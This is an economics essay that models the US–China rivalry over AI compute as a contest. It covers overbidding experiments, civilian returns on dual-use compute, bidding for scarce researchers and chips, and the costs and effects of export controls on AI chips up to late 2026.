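The median overstates how much two rivals overspend. Sheremeta estimates that spending exceeds equilibrium by about 22% when two people compete, each has a budget equal to the prize, and opponents change from round to round. In the fixed-prize example, that would raise each side's spending from 25 to about 30 and dissipation from 50% to 61%. Lim and colleagues, whose experiment Sheremeta describes, found that the excess grew with the number of players, from 30% with two to 61% with four and 230% with nine. Equilibrium spending would use up 50%, 75% and 89% of the prize, so these groups must have spent about 65%, 121% and 293% of it.

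Mistakes explain part of the overspending. A confused person who picks a number at random will, on average, overspend if the budget is large and underspend if it is small. Sheremeta tested this with four players, a prize of 120 and equilibrium spending of 22.5 per player. People spent an average of 29.3 with a budget of 60 and 21.0 with a budget of 40. The only two experiments in the review that found no significant overspending also gave people budgets that were small relative to the prize.

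Some people also enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of another contest, Sheremeta asked the participants to bid for a prize worth nothing. More than 40% still paid to compete, and those who bid more in this round had tended to bid more for the real prize.

In experiments, overbidding rises and then falls as budgets grow, whereas the mistake theory implies that random errors should keep growing with the budget. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) had groups of three students compete for 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds, with an equilibrium bid of 40. Students with a budget of 90 tokens per round bid 46.4 on average, those with 180 bid 69.5, and those with 540 bid 45.9, which was not significantly above the equilibrium. Baik and colleagues think the richest students cared less about the prize. In support of this, they found that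 students also bid less when given the middle budget plus a fixed payment that they could not bid. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in pooled data from the 30 experiments.

A national investment program involves many people, and groups seem to do worse than individuals. *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* reports that material losses in contests between groups reached 257% of the predicted level, and 869% when members could punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Pressure to contribute would help a group produce something, but in these contests it made both groups poorer.

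Experiments in which people can also produce give different results. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's model, including the paradox of power, in 24 sessions with 279 participants. Behavior was much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation, and departures from equilibrium were usually toward cooperation. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) gave each player an endowment to divide between conflict and income. The equilibrium was to spend half of it on conflict, as in the example with R at 100, but if neither player spent anything on conflict, both kept everything. When the same two people met repeatedly, conflict spending fell considerably because some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after a costly start. For a pair to stop, someone had to leave themselves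 open to attack and decline to take a beaten opponent's income.

So these experiments do not show that rivals always overspend. Chowdhury and colleagues add that two-player all-pay auctions do not necessarily produce overspending, and that overspending usually declines as people repeat a simple contest and learn. Governments have analysts and far more time to think than a student in an hour-long session, but they get very few rounds in which to learn, and their officials are not spending their own money.

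### How large the losses could be

Economists usually measure inefficiency by deadweight losses, the value of trades and work that taxes or tariffs discourage. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that the costs of conflict are far larger and that the profession has neglected them. They cite estimates of 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP for the deadweight loss from taxes and 0.01% to 0.2% for trade restrictions. World military spending was about 2.3% of world GDP in 2023, and wars add further costs. The Iraq and Afghanistan wars cost the United States alone an estimated $4 trillion to $6 trillion, and the average cost of conflict across a large sample of countries is an estimated 8% of consumption.

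The gap between the costs of conflict and those of trade restrictions is so large that even substantial errors in the estimates would not reverse the comparison. The comparison with taxes is closer. Military spending alone falls within the range of estimates for tax losses, so the argument depends on adding the costs of wars, civil wars and crime. Deadweight losses are also net of benefits, whereas military budgets are gross costs. This distinction disappears in the fixed-prize model, where the rivals' spending cancels out and all of it is waste. But real armies also deter third parties, and an army that one country could safely do without might be necessary for its neighbor.

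AI capital spending is already close to half of the roughly $2 trillion that the world spent on its militaries in 2023. Skaperdas and Vaidya's argument applies only to the part of AI spending that is due to rivalry and brings no other return. They accept that military research has led to civilian technologies, including the internet and computers, but ask why a government should pay for weapons in the hope of such by-products when it could fund civilian research directly.

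## When the same chips serve the economy and the military

Skaperdas and Vaidya's objection to buying weapons in the hope of civilian by-products concerns products that are primarily military. Companies mostly buy compute to serve paying customers, and any advantage it gives their country over a rival is a by-product. How much this lowers the cost of the rivalry depends on whether one purchase serves both purposes.

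### How compute can be dual-use

A chip runs one job at a time, so a data center cannot sell the hours it spends simulating missile flights. Chip-hours therefore fit the basic guns-versus-butter model, and G should include only the hours used for the contest. If a country spends 100 on compute and uses a tenth of the hours for intelligence work, its G is 10. Using 100 in the contest formula would overstate G tenfold.

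Unlike a chip-hour, a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, so one copy can help an accountant while another helps an intelligence analyst. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, suggests that a model trained for medical diagnosis could also help with battlefield triage, and that one built for customer support could analyze intelligence. A company's full spending on training can then count toward the contest while the model also earns money from customers. Running the copies still takes chip-hours, which serve one user at a time.

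One AI model might also help a country in two contests with the same rival, say for military strength and for export markets. *Interconnected Contests* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou, 2025) studies rivals whose effort in one battle partly counts in others. If both rivals have the same spillovers between battles, their total spending and payoffs do not depend on how strong the spillovers are. Suppose there are two prizes of 50 and m is 1. Without spillovers, each country spends 12.5 on each prize, or 25 in all. If one model serves fully in both contests, each country competes for a combined prize of 100 and again spends 25. Unequal spillovers change the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a player whose effort carries over strongly enough drives its rival out of one battle, even though the rival has lower costs. A country that could move commercial models into its armed forces more easily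 than its rival would have an advantage of this kind.

Finally, a government could take over civilian data centers in a crisis. A rival that expects this will take it into account when bargaining, even while the data centers serve only customers, just as it takes unused arms into account. Hickey lists the costs of converting civilian AI to military use: further research, fitting the models to military hardware, testing them, and making them work with existing defense systems. A model of this case must specify what share of civilian capacity would count as guns.

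### Spending that pays for part of itself

The trained model is the case that departs furthest from the standard theory. Suppose every unit a country spends on the contest also gives back b in civilian value, win or lose. Country 1's payoff becomes

p1 × P − (1 − b)G1

1. One more unit costs 1 and gives back b, so its net cost is 1 − b.
2. When the rivals are identical, the unit adds mP/(4G) to the expected prize, as before.
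3. Each country stops where mP/(4G) = 1 − b, which gives G = mP/(4(1 − b)).

The table uses an invented prize of 100 and m = 1.

| Civilian return, b | Each spends | Each gets back | Net loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 225 | 25 |

The net loss stays the same because a higher b makes guns cheaper, and each country buys more of them until its net outlay is back at mP/4. At b = 0.9 each country spends two and a half times the value of the prize but loses exactly what it would have lost on missiles, so the level of spending does not measure waste. The joint optimum is still zero because every unit returns less than it costs. Overinvestment therefore rises from 25 to 250, while the damage it does stays at 25.

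By the same formula, a given level of spending implies a smaller mP when customers cover part of the cost. In the earlier example, two rivals each spent $500 billion a year, and mP came to $2 trillion. If revenue from customers covered 90 percent of that cost, the same spending would imply an mP of $200 billion.

*Optimal reimbursement schemes in contests* (Chowdhury, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes six arrangements, including one in which an outsider refunds part of both rivals' spending. The algebra is the same as for a civilian return, but a refund moves money from one party to another, whereas a civilian return is new value. A tax break for data centers is a refund paid for by the country's own taxpayers, so it should not count toward b, even though it makes companies build more in the same way.

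That result also requires the loser to keep its civilian return. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies contests in which spending changes the value of the winner's reward, and applies the idea to wars of investment such as Cold War defense spending. Under the ratio form, if only the winner recovers b on its own spending, G becomes mP/(4 − 2b − mb). With the same prize of 100, each country then spends 40 at b = 0.5 and loses 30. At b = 0.9 it spends 77 and loses 42. A high civilian return then makes the rivalry more wasteful, because it raises the value of winning as well as lowering the cost of guns. The waste from an AI rivalry therefore depends heavily on whether the country that falls behind would still have customers for its data centers.

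If b reaches 1, each unit pays for itself, so a country would keep buying without limit and the formula has no answer. In practice, a country puts compute to its most valuable uses first, so the return on each further unit falls.

### Why a little overbuilding is cheap

In an invented example, G units of compute bring a country 20√G in civilian value, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The last unit is worth 10/√G. Each unit costs 1, so a country with no rival builds until the last unit is worth 1, at G = 100. The compute is then worth 200 and costs 100, for a gain of 100.

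A rival adds the contest's reward for building. With m at 1, each country now stops where

10/√G + P/(4G) = 1

| Prize, P | Each spends | Civilian value of the last unit | Loss for each | Loss if guns had no civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 146 | 0.83 | 4 | 25 |
| 400 | 262 | 0.62 | 38 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 466 | 0.46 | 134 | 250 |

A prize of 100 raises spending by almost half but costs each country only about 4. At the commercial optimum of 100, the last unit just pays for itself, so the next one loses only half a cent on the dollar. The 46 units between 100 and 146 lose about 9 cents on the dollar on average. The next 320 lose about 41 cents, because less useful work remains for them to do. In this example, a country that spends G loses (√G − 10)², which is near zero just above the optimum and then grows quickly.

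The damage therefore depends on how large the prize, P, is compared with the commercial market. The rivalry is a minor distortion when P equals the 100 that the countries would have spent anyway, but a serious one when P is ten times that.

Profits are a poor guide to whether a country has overbuilt. With a prize of 100, the compute is worth 96 more than it costs, so the data centers look like a success even though the country built too much. With a prize of 1,000, they bring in 432 and cost 466, an accounting loss of 34. The true loss is 134, because the country could have made 100 by building less. Companies may also overbuild for their own competitive reasons, so an accounting loss need not stem from national rivalry.

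The first extra units cost little because demand falls off gradually. If customers wanted exactly 100 units of compute, the 101st would be a complete waste. A prize P of 400 or less would then cause no overbuilding, because at 100 units the contest's reward for one more is P/400, which is no more than the cost of 1. With a prize of 1,000, each country would spend 250 and lose 150, compared with 134 when demand falls off gradually.

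### Civilian capacity as a reserve

The same example can include convertible capacity. Let a share c of civilian compute count as guns, and let each country also buy purely military compute at the same price. The prize is 100, m is 1, and civilian value is again 20 times the square root of civilian compute.

| Share that converts, c | Civilian compute | Purely military compute | Loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
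| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 123 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 146 | 0 | 4 |

Compute that can be converted to military use replaces purely military compute, which would have earned nothing. Once the convertible share c passes about 17%, neither country buys any purely military compute. Raising c further has no effect on spending, because it increases both countries' military strength in the same proportion.

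These figures leave out the harm to customers who lose access to data centers in a crisis, which could be large in an economy that runs on AI. They also assume both countries are equally good at converting civilian compute to military use. If one could convert faster, it would have an advantage like the weight that favors one side in the contest formula, and the slower country might want dedicated military compute as insurance.

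### When markets would build too little

All these examples treat the commercial optimum as the right amount of compute, but companies may buy less than is best for their country. Knowledge spreads beyond the company that pays for it, and the company cannot charge everyone who benefits. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) cites one estimate that American research and development (R&D) has a gross return to society of 67%, and another of 55% for private R&D alone. Both are much higher than most estimates of the companies' own returns.

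Suppose compute is worth 30√G to the country as a whole, but its buyers can charge for only 20√G. With no rival, they still spend 100, although the best amount for the country is 225. A prize of 100 again raises spending to 146, and the country ends up about 16 better off than with no rival, even before counting the prize. A prize of 300 raises spending to 225. A prize of 1,000 raises it to 466, which leaves the country 18 worse off than with no rival.

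Rivalry helps here only because whoever decides on the spending counts the prize and ignores the spillovers. A government that already paid for the missing research would reach 225 without a rival, and rivalry would then make it spend too much. The 67% and 55% are also returns on research, not on data centers. Data center owners can charge for much of what their centers do, so the spillover may be large for compute used by researchers and small for compute used to answer customers' questions.

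Rivalry between countries can raise support for research. Fieldhouse and Mertens say that national security concerns and competition with China motivated the R&D provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, which authorized a large increase in federal research funding. They estimate that these provisions would raise American productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more. At its peak, the extra output from the nondefense research alone would exceed $40 billion in a single year, more than the R&D provisions would cost over a decade. But those gains require Congress to provide all the money it authorized, and Fieldhouse and Mertens find that Congress usually targets R&D when it cuts deficits.

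### What military research has given back

Several studies find that military spending leads companies to do more research. Atkinson (2014), in *Both Guns and Butter?*, describes Mirko Draca's work on American military purchases from 1966 to 2003. A 10% increase in these purchases raised both corporate R&D and patenting by 0.7%, twice the effect of an equal increase in civilian sales. During the early Reagan administration, military purchases made up 4% of companies' sales but accounted for 11.4% of patenting and 6.5% of corporate R&D. Gawora (2021), in *Fact of the Week*, reports a comparison of US states by Gianluca Pallante, Emanuele Russo and Andrea Roventini, in which a 1% increase in military R&D raised private R&D by 0.11% to 0.14%.

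Such comparisons can mislead if governments give research money to industries that are already growing. To address this, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used predicted changes in defense R&D to isolate government funding that did not respond to an industry's prospects. With data on French firms and on industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, they also found that public research funding increased private research spending. The effect on productivity was statistically significant, but Fieldhouse and Mertens call it economically small.

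More private research does little for an economy if the results are useful only to the military. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens 2023) looks directly for effects on productivity. It uses the postwar budget history of five American agencies to identify large funding changes that were mostly unexpected and did not respond to the state of the economy, then tracks business productivity for up to 15 years after each one. When nondefense funding rose enough to increase the government's accumulated research by 1%, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. The implied return was 140% to 210%.

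They found little evidence of any lasting gain from defense research, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter. They suggest the gains might be smaller because the military classifies much of its research and because defense money goes mostly to developing and improving products, whereas nondefense money supports more basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. Private R&D rose after an increase in defense funding, but the rise later reversed.

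This does not show that rivalry produces useless research, because most of the additional nondefense money went to NASA, whose budget was largest during the space race with the Soviet Union. NASA's work counts as civilian in these statistics even though superpower competition helped fund it. If that pattern holds for AI, a rivalry that funds open research and commercial models would have a much higher b than one that funds classified systems.

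Critics of military research also argue that it crowds out better uses of the same talent and money. *The Economics of War* (2026) combines the benefit and the cost in one formula. If x is the military's share of output, productivity is

A0(1 + φx − χx²)

where A0 is productivity with no military spending. The number φ measures what defense research and experience in high-tech industries add, and χ measures what secrecy, misallocation and the diversion of scientists take away. Military spending also leaves less output to invest, so growth depends on this expression multiplied by 1 − x. With invented values of 3 for φ and 20 for χ, productivity is highest when the military takes 7.5% of output, but the contribution to growth is highest at 4.6%. If φ is below 1, any military spending lowers growth. The formula assumes that productivity eventually falls, so it cannot show that a real country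 has spent past the peak.

Crowding out can occur even when military research has large spillovers. If a defense project returns 30 cents per dollar in civilian value and draws engineers from work that would have returned 50 cents per dollar more than it cost, the country loses on the exchange, leaving aside the prize. The value of b for compute should therefore be what it returns beyond what the same chips, power and engineers would have produced elsewhere.

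### Telling military AI from civilian AI

To estimate b, or even G, an outsider has to know which part of a country's compute serves the military. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe two properties of a technology that determine how hard this is and what an inspection would reveal. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, whether countries develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Where integration is high, an inspector who checks one use is likely to learn secrets about many others.

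Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely the technology is integrated into the military and the civilian economy. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, so the great powers could limit them in the 1920s without inspecting one another's shipyards. Drones, cyber weapons and modern space systems are hard to distinguish and widely integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where almost no arms control agreements have emerged. Based on this pattern, they expect AI to fall there too, though it was not one of the technologies they rated.

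Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because its military and civilian uses are inseparable. But that may not explain the difference from nuclear technology, whose military and civilian uses Vaynman and Volpe rate as hard to distinguish on every count, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments still accepted inspections, since nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of the economy and inspecting them reveals little about anything else. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, AI differs from nuclear technology because it is integrated into the wider economy.

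Hickey rates the distinguishability of each stage of building an AI system as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, and high for military hardware. Satellites might detect the power use and heat of a large training run, but they could not show what the model was for. Adapting a finished model to a military task can be cheap, because it takes far less data than the original training. Battlefield systems are easier to recognize, since they need durable and secure chips more than fast ones. The small models on Ukraine's onboard computers, which Gupta and Reddie described in 2026, are an example. The high-security data centers in *America's AI Action Plan* would also make some military compute identifiable by its location, but intelligence analysis and weapons research can run on ordinary commercial chips.

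A rival that cannot tell economic compute from military compute may treat all of a country's compute as guns. Suppose a country spends 100 on compute but puts only 10 into the contest. With m at 1 and a prize of 1,000, its rival's best reply to the true figure is 90, but its best reply to 100 is 216, so the mistake more than doubles the rival's spending. With a prize of only 100, the best reply is 22 to the true figure and zero to the mistaken one, because the rival concludes that it cannot catch up. Being unable to tell the two uses apart therefore raises the rival's spending when the prize is large and can lower it when the prize is small.

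## Scarce chips and researchers, and export controls that raise a rival's costs

In every example so far, a unit of compute has cost 1 however much the two countries bought. In practice, training a skilled researcher or building a chip factory takes years. When both countries want more of something scarce, part of their extra spending only raises its price, and that money goes to the sellers. How much the rivalry wastes therefore depends on what the countries are buying.

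### Bidding for researchers

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a fixed prize by hiring from a pool of N researchers, so that G counts people.

1. One more researcher raises a country's chance of winning by m/(4G), as before.
2. The rivals split the pool evenly, so G is N/2 and the gain is m/(2N), which is worth mP/(2N).
3. Each country keeps hiring until a researcher costs as much as he or she adds, so competition pushes pay up to mP/(2N).

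In a hypothetical case with a prize P of 100, m equal to 1 and ten researchers, each researcher earns 5. Each country hires five and spends 25, the same mP/4 that it spent on guns. The guns used up steel and labor, but the salaries go to the researchers, so if they live in the two countries, the countries together lose nothing. A treaty capping salaries would save no resources, because the same people would do the same work and their employers would keep more of the money.

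The real cost of the rivalry is the value of what the researchers would have produced otherwise. If each would have produced 2 in ordinary science, that cost is 20, and the other 30 is a transfer.

The formula applies when each country treats its rival's staff as given, but in a fixed pool, any researcher one country hires is lost to the other. With the ten researchers split evenly, adding an eleventh from outside raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, while taking one from the rival raises it to 60%. A country that accounts for this will pay up to mP/N, twice what the formula gives, and if m is 1, the researchers collect the whole prize. Similarly, if both governments paid half of every researcher's salary, salaries would double and neither country would gain a researcher.

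The United States and China draw on overlapping pools of researchers. Researchers from China made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Such a researcher might work in Beijing or in California, and only the place of work matters in the contest formula. Over a decade the pool can also grow, and then part of the high pay does bring in new researchers.

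### Chips and electricity

The supply of most things a country buys for AI is neither fixed nor unlimited. Let e be the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. Each country still spends mP/4 as long as it takes the price as given. If e is constant, a share e/(1 + e) of that money covers real costs, and the rest is profit for the sellers. The values of e below are invented, and the two countries together spend 50 in each row.

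| Input | e | Resources used up | Transfer to sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Advanced chips | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Electricity | 3 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Data center buildings | 9 | 45 | 5 |

American export rules treat the capacity to make advanced chips as nearly fixed in the short run. Since January 2026, conditions published in the Federal Register have required companies that want to sell certain chips to China to show that the sales will not divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. When capacity is nearly fixed, a chip is like a researcher in that one more for China means one fewer for the United States.

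Electricity supply is easier to expand, at least in China, which Chan reported added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. In four years it has built the equivalent of the entire American grid. He also cited a forecast that American data centers will use about 9% of the country's electricity by 2030, more than twice as much electricity as they used in 2024. The same rise in demand probably raises prices more in the United States, where permits and grid connections are slow.

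Who the sellers are also matters, because when a Chinese company buys an Nvidia chip, the markup goes to a company in the rival country.

### When one rival pays more for each unit

Export controls are meant to make compute expensive for one side only. In a contest with a fixed prize and m = 1, suppose a unit of compute costs country 1 c1 and country 2 c2.

1. One more unit raises country 1's expected prize by P × G2/(G1 + G2)², and country 1 stops when this equals c1.
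2. Country 2 stops when P × G1/(G1 + G2)² equals c2.
3. Dividing one condition by the other gives G1/G2 = c2/c1, so c1G1 = c2G2. The two countries spend the same amount of money, and the one with the lower cost gets more for it.
4. Substituting back, each spends P × c1c2/(c1 + c2)², and country 1 wins with probability c2/(c1 + c2).

The table uses an invented prize of 100 and keeps c1 at 1.

| Rival's unit cost | Each spends | Country 1's chance of winning | Country 1 can expect | Rival can expect |
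|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 91% | 82.6 | 0.8 |

Doubling the rival's cost cuts both countries' spending and leaves the rival with half as much compute as country 1. Effective export controls should reduce the part of American spending that is due to rivalry, because staying ahead of a weaker rival costs less. If m is 0.5, the same doubling raises country 1's chance of winning only to 59%.

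Civilian returns make export controls more powerful. If each unit of compute has a civilian return of 0.5 that even the loser keeps, doubling the rival's price from 1 to 2 triples its net cost, from 0.5 to 1.5, and raises country 1's chance of winning to 75%. The rival's purchases fall from 50 units to 12.5, so it also loses most of its civilian returns, while country 1's purchases fall from 50 units to 37.5.

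Where the rival's money goes depends on the form of the export control. If the United States doubled the price of chips with an export tax, half of the 22.2 that China spends would go to the US Treasury. If a ban instead forced China to make the same chips at twice the cost, the extra money would pay for more labor and machinery, with no offsetting gain to anyone.

### When a leader gains from holding a rival back

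Raising a rival's costs always helps in a fixed-prize contest, but Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, find that it does not always help when the rival's output is part of what the two sides might fight over. Their model has a technology leader and a laggard. Technology is dual-use, so improving it makes a country more productive at both guns and butter, much as if it had more resources. With some probability there is peace, each country keeps its own butter, and the guns are useless. Otherwise the two contest all the butter, with m at 1. Before either country arms, the leader decides whether to share its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept.

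Sharing makes the laggard more productive. The laggard then makes more butter, so there is more to divide, but it also makes more guns, and the leader has to respond. The table applies the model's formulas to a hypothetical leader with effective resources of 100, assuming conflict is certain.

| Laggard's effective resources | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Leader ends with | Laggard ends with |
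|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 | 5 | 64.2 | 17.9 |
| 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the laggard has less than a third of the leader's resources, the same threshold as in the paradox of power, it puts all the gains from better technology into guns and makes no butter, so the leader loses. Above a third, the laggard starts to make butter and the leader gains from further improvement. The leader therefore does worst against a rival with a third of its resources. If the leader's resources are 100, full sharing would leave it with 50, so it refuses to share with any laggard whose resources are below 12.5 and shares with any laggard above that.

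Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap, because leaders refuse to help the countries furthest behind. The trap shrinks when peace is more likely. With an even chance of peace, the leader in this example refuses to share only when the laggard is below about 5. The trap grows when the laggard is poor at absorbing new technology. If sharing would raise the laggard only to 60, the leader refuses to share with any laggard below 22.5. If sharing would raise it only to a third of the leader's level, the leader always refuses.

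Taken literally, this model does not support American controls on China. China's economy is far larger than an eighth of the American one, and in the model a leader gains by sharing its technology with a rival of that relative size. Camacho and colleagues also show that a leader always offers its technology to a laggard with more than three times its basic resources, if the laggard can fully absorb it. In the model those resources are labor, and China has about four times the American population.

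Supporters of controls can reply that the United States does not expect a share of Chinese output in a conflict, so a richer China adds nothing to the prize and only buys more guns. This is the fixed-prize case, in which blocking always benefits the leader. Sharing might still benefit Americans in peacetime, through cheaper goods or new medicines, but the model leaves trade out. The model's results also depend on its assumptions about production. If returns to making butter diminish strongly enough, the leader can lose from any improvement in the laggard's technology.

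An earlier version of the paper found that a leader would always offer purely civilian technology, which only helps to make butter, but that the laggard might refuse it. A laggard that gets better at making butter arms less and the leader arms more, so the laggard can end up weaker.

To test the theory, Camacho and colleagues counted patents that inventors in one country obtained in another from 1995 to 2018, as a measure of technology transfer, and used sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Sanctions alone had no clear effect. When sanctions were in place between a leader and a laggard, a 10% wider gap in patents was associated with about 1% fewer cross-border patents, and a 10% larger stock of patents in the laggard was associated with about 2% more, as the theory predicted. The result for the laggard's patent stock was no longer statistically significant when the comparison was limited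 to the top and bottom quarters of countries.

The data cover all patents and do not count dual-use technology separately. Companies also seek patents where they expect to sell, so filings could drop under sanctions because companies lost a market, even if no government decided to withhold technology.

### Pricing a chip ban

*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) combines a military contest with trade, which Camacho and colleagues leave out. In the model, each government taxes households to buy military goods, and its security depends on how much it has relative to its rival. An export tax on a dual-use good raises the price that the foreign military pays, but it also raises the price of foreign products that contain the good, some of which the exporting country buys back.

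In one illustration, roughly 20 cents of each dollar of American chips sold to China ends up with the Chinese military, and roughly 10 cents returns to the United States inside electronics. If only those two effects mattered, a tax on these sales would be worthwhile whenever Americans valued a dollar of extra cost to the Chinese military at more than 50 cents. The case for a tax is weaker for chips that China can easily make itself, because taxing them does little to raise its military's costs. A government that can only allow or forbid a sale will ban it if the ideal tax is high enough.

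Alekseev and Lin also estimate P, the value to the United States of winning a military contest with China. They assume that the government spends on arms until another dollar is worth as much there as it would be to households, and infer P from 2018 spending. This is equivalent to solving G = mP/4 for P, which gives P = 4G/m. They set m at 0.5, based on how Western military spending responded to Eastern bloc spending from 1950 to 2021. Their estimates of m range from 0.40 to 0.52.

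The headline estimate of P is 2.5 times annual US GDP, but it depends heavily on what counts as guns.

| What counts as American guns | G, % of US GDP | P, % of US GDP, at fixed prices | P, % of US GDP, after wages adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's budget | 3.3 | 27 | 36 |
| Plus the existing arsenal | 16.4 | 132 | 179 |
| Plus allies' budgets and arsenals | 22.7 | 183 | 249 |

The estimated prize grows sevenfold with no change in annual US spending. A country with a large arsenal gains little from one more weapon, so if it keeps buying, the model implies that it values the prize very highly. Inferring P from compute would have the same problem, since a year's purchases and the stock of installed chips would give very different answers. The method also assumes that the government has chosen its spending well and that all of it is aimed at China, so the estimate cannot show whether the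 United States spends too much.

In Alekseev and Lin's simulations, American export taxes applied alone improve the US military position relative to China by 1.7%, while China's export taxes improve its own position by 2.1%. If American allies join in, the American effect becomes three times as large as China's. Smuggling through other countries more than halves the effects. Much of the benefit also disappears if the target government can raise taxes to protect its military budget, because its households then absorb most of the damage.

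Industrial policy, meaning subsidies that move resources into a country's own defense industries, improves the military position by 11%, about five times as much as trade policy, mainly because countries make most of their military goods at home. With m at 0.5, an 11% improvement raises a 50% chance of winning to only 51.3%, and a 1.7% improvement raises it to 50.2%.

These numbers describe armed forces in 2018 and may not carry over to AI. Companies in the United States and allied countries control a far larger share of the supply of advanced AI chips than of steel or engines, so a ban on chips should hurt China more than the average export tax in the model. Alekseev and Lin suggest that Nvidia's AI chips may be a chokepoint for innovation, even if ordinary semiconductors are easy to stockpile and replace in weapons production.

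### The controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the first rules did not fully account for what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips, and relied too much on a limit on connection speed between chips, which manufacturers could get around. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a processor more advanced than the controls were meant to allow China to make.

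In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for certain chips and began to judge each application on its merits, but it limited sales of each product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to American customers (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The head of BIS pressed staff to approve Nvidia's H200 faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

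US approvals of AI chip sales to China ran far ahead of deliveries. An EconoTimes article (2026) describes records, released by a House committee in November, of licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July, while officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinizing the trade. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported on November 18 that Nvidia had since sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter and then stopped shipping them.

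The day after that report, a new rule on renting chips took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account, exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold equals the computing power of roughly 760 H200s, based on that chip's published speed. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration never enforced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips need no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury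 secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### The price of a lost sale

Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with the Chinese labs, argues for tighter controls in *2028* (2026). It cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Increasing the lead from the sevenfold figure that Dan Wang reported to elevenfold would raise the American chance of winning from 88% to 92% if m is 1, or from 73% to 77% if m is 0.5.

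The most obvious cost of export controls is lost sales. At the pace of Nvidia's last quarter of shipments, a year of sales to China would bring in $9.6 billion. Suppose those chips would increase China's compute by a tenth, an invented figure. With a sevenfold lead and m at 1, the American chance of winning would fall from 87.5% to 86.4%. Refusing the sales would then be worthwhile if the prize were worth more than about $900 billion. That threshold is too high, if anything, because revenue overstates the profit Nvidia gives up.

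Export controls on chips cost the seller least during a shortage, which is also when an extra chip is most valuable to the rival. When factories are full, Nvidia can sell a chip it can't export to the rival to someone else and loses only the difference in price, but when factories have spare capacity, it loses the whole profit on the sale.

### The rival's cheapest way around

Export controls raise a rival's cost only to that of the cheapest source still available. If China could make a comparable chip at four times the normal cost but smuggle one in at one and a half times, c2 would be 1.5, and the American chance of winning in the fixed-prize example would be 60%, compared with 80% if c2 were 4.

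Making chips at home is the route that has attracted the most money. Chan told Congress that domestic chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. He concludes that controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run. Anthropic doubts the longer-run effect, pointing out that Beijing's big chip programs began years before the controls. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

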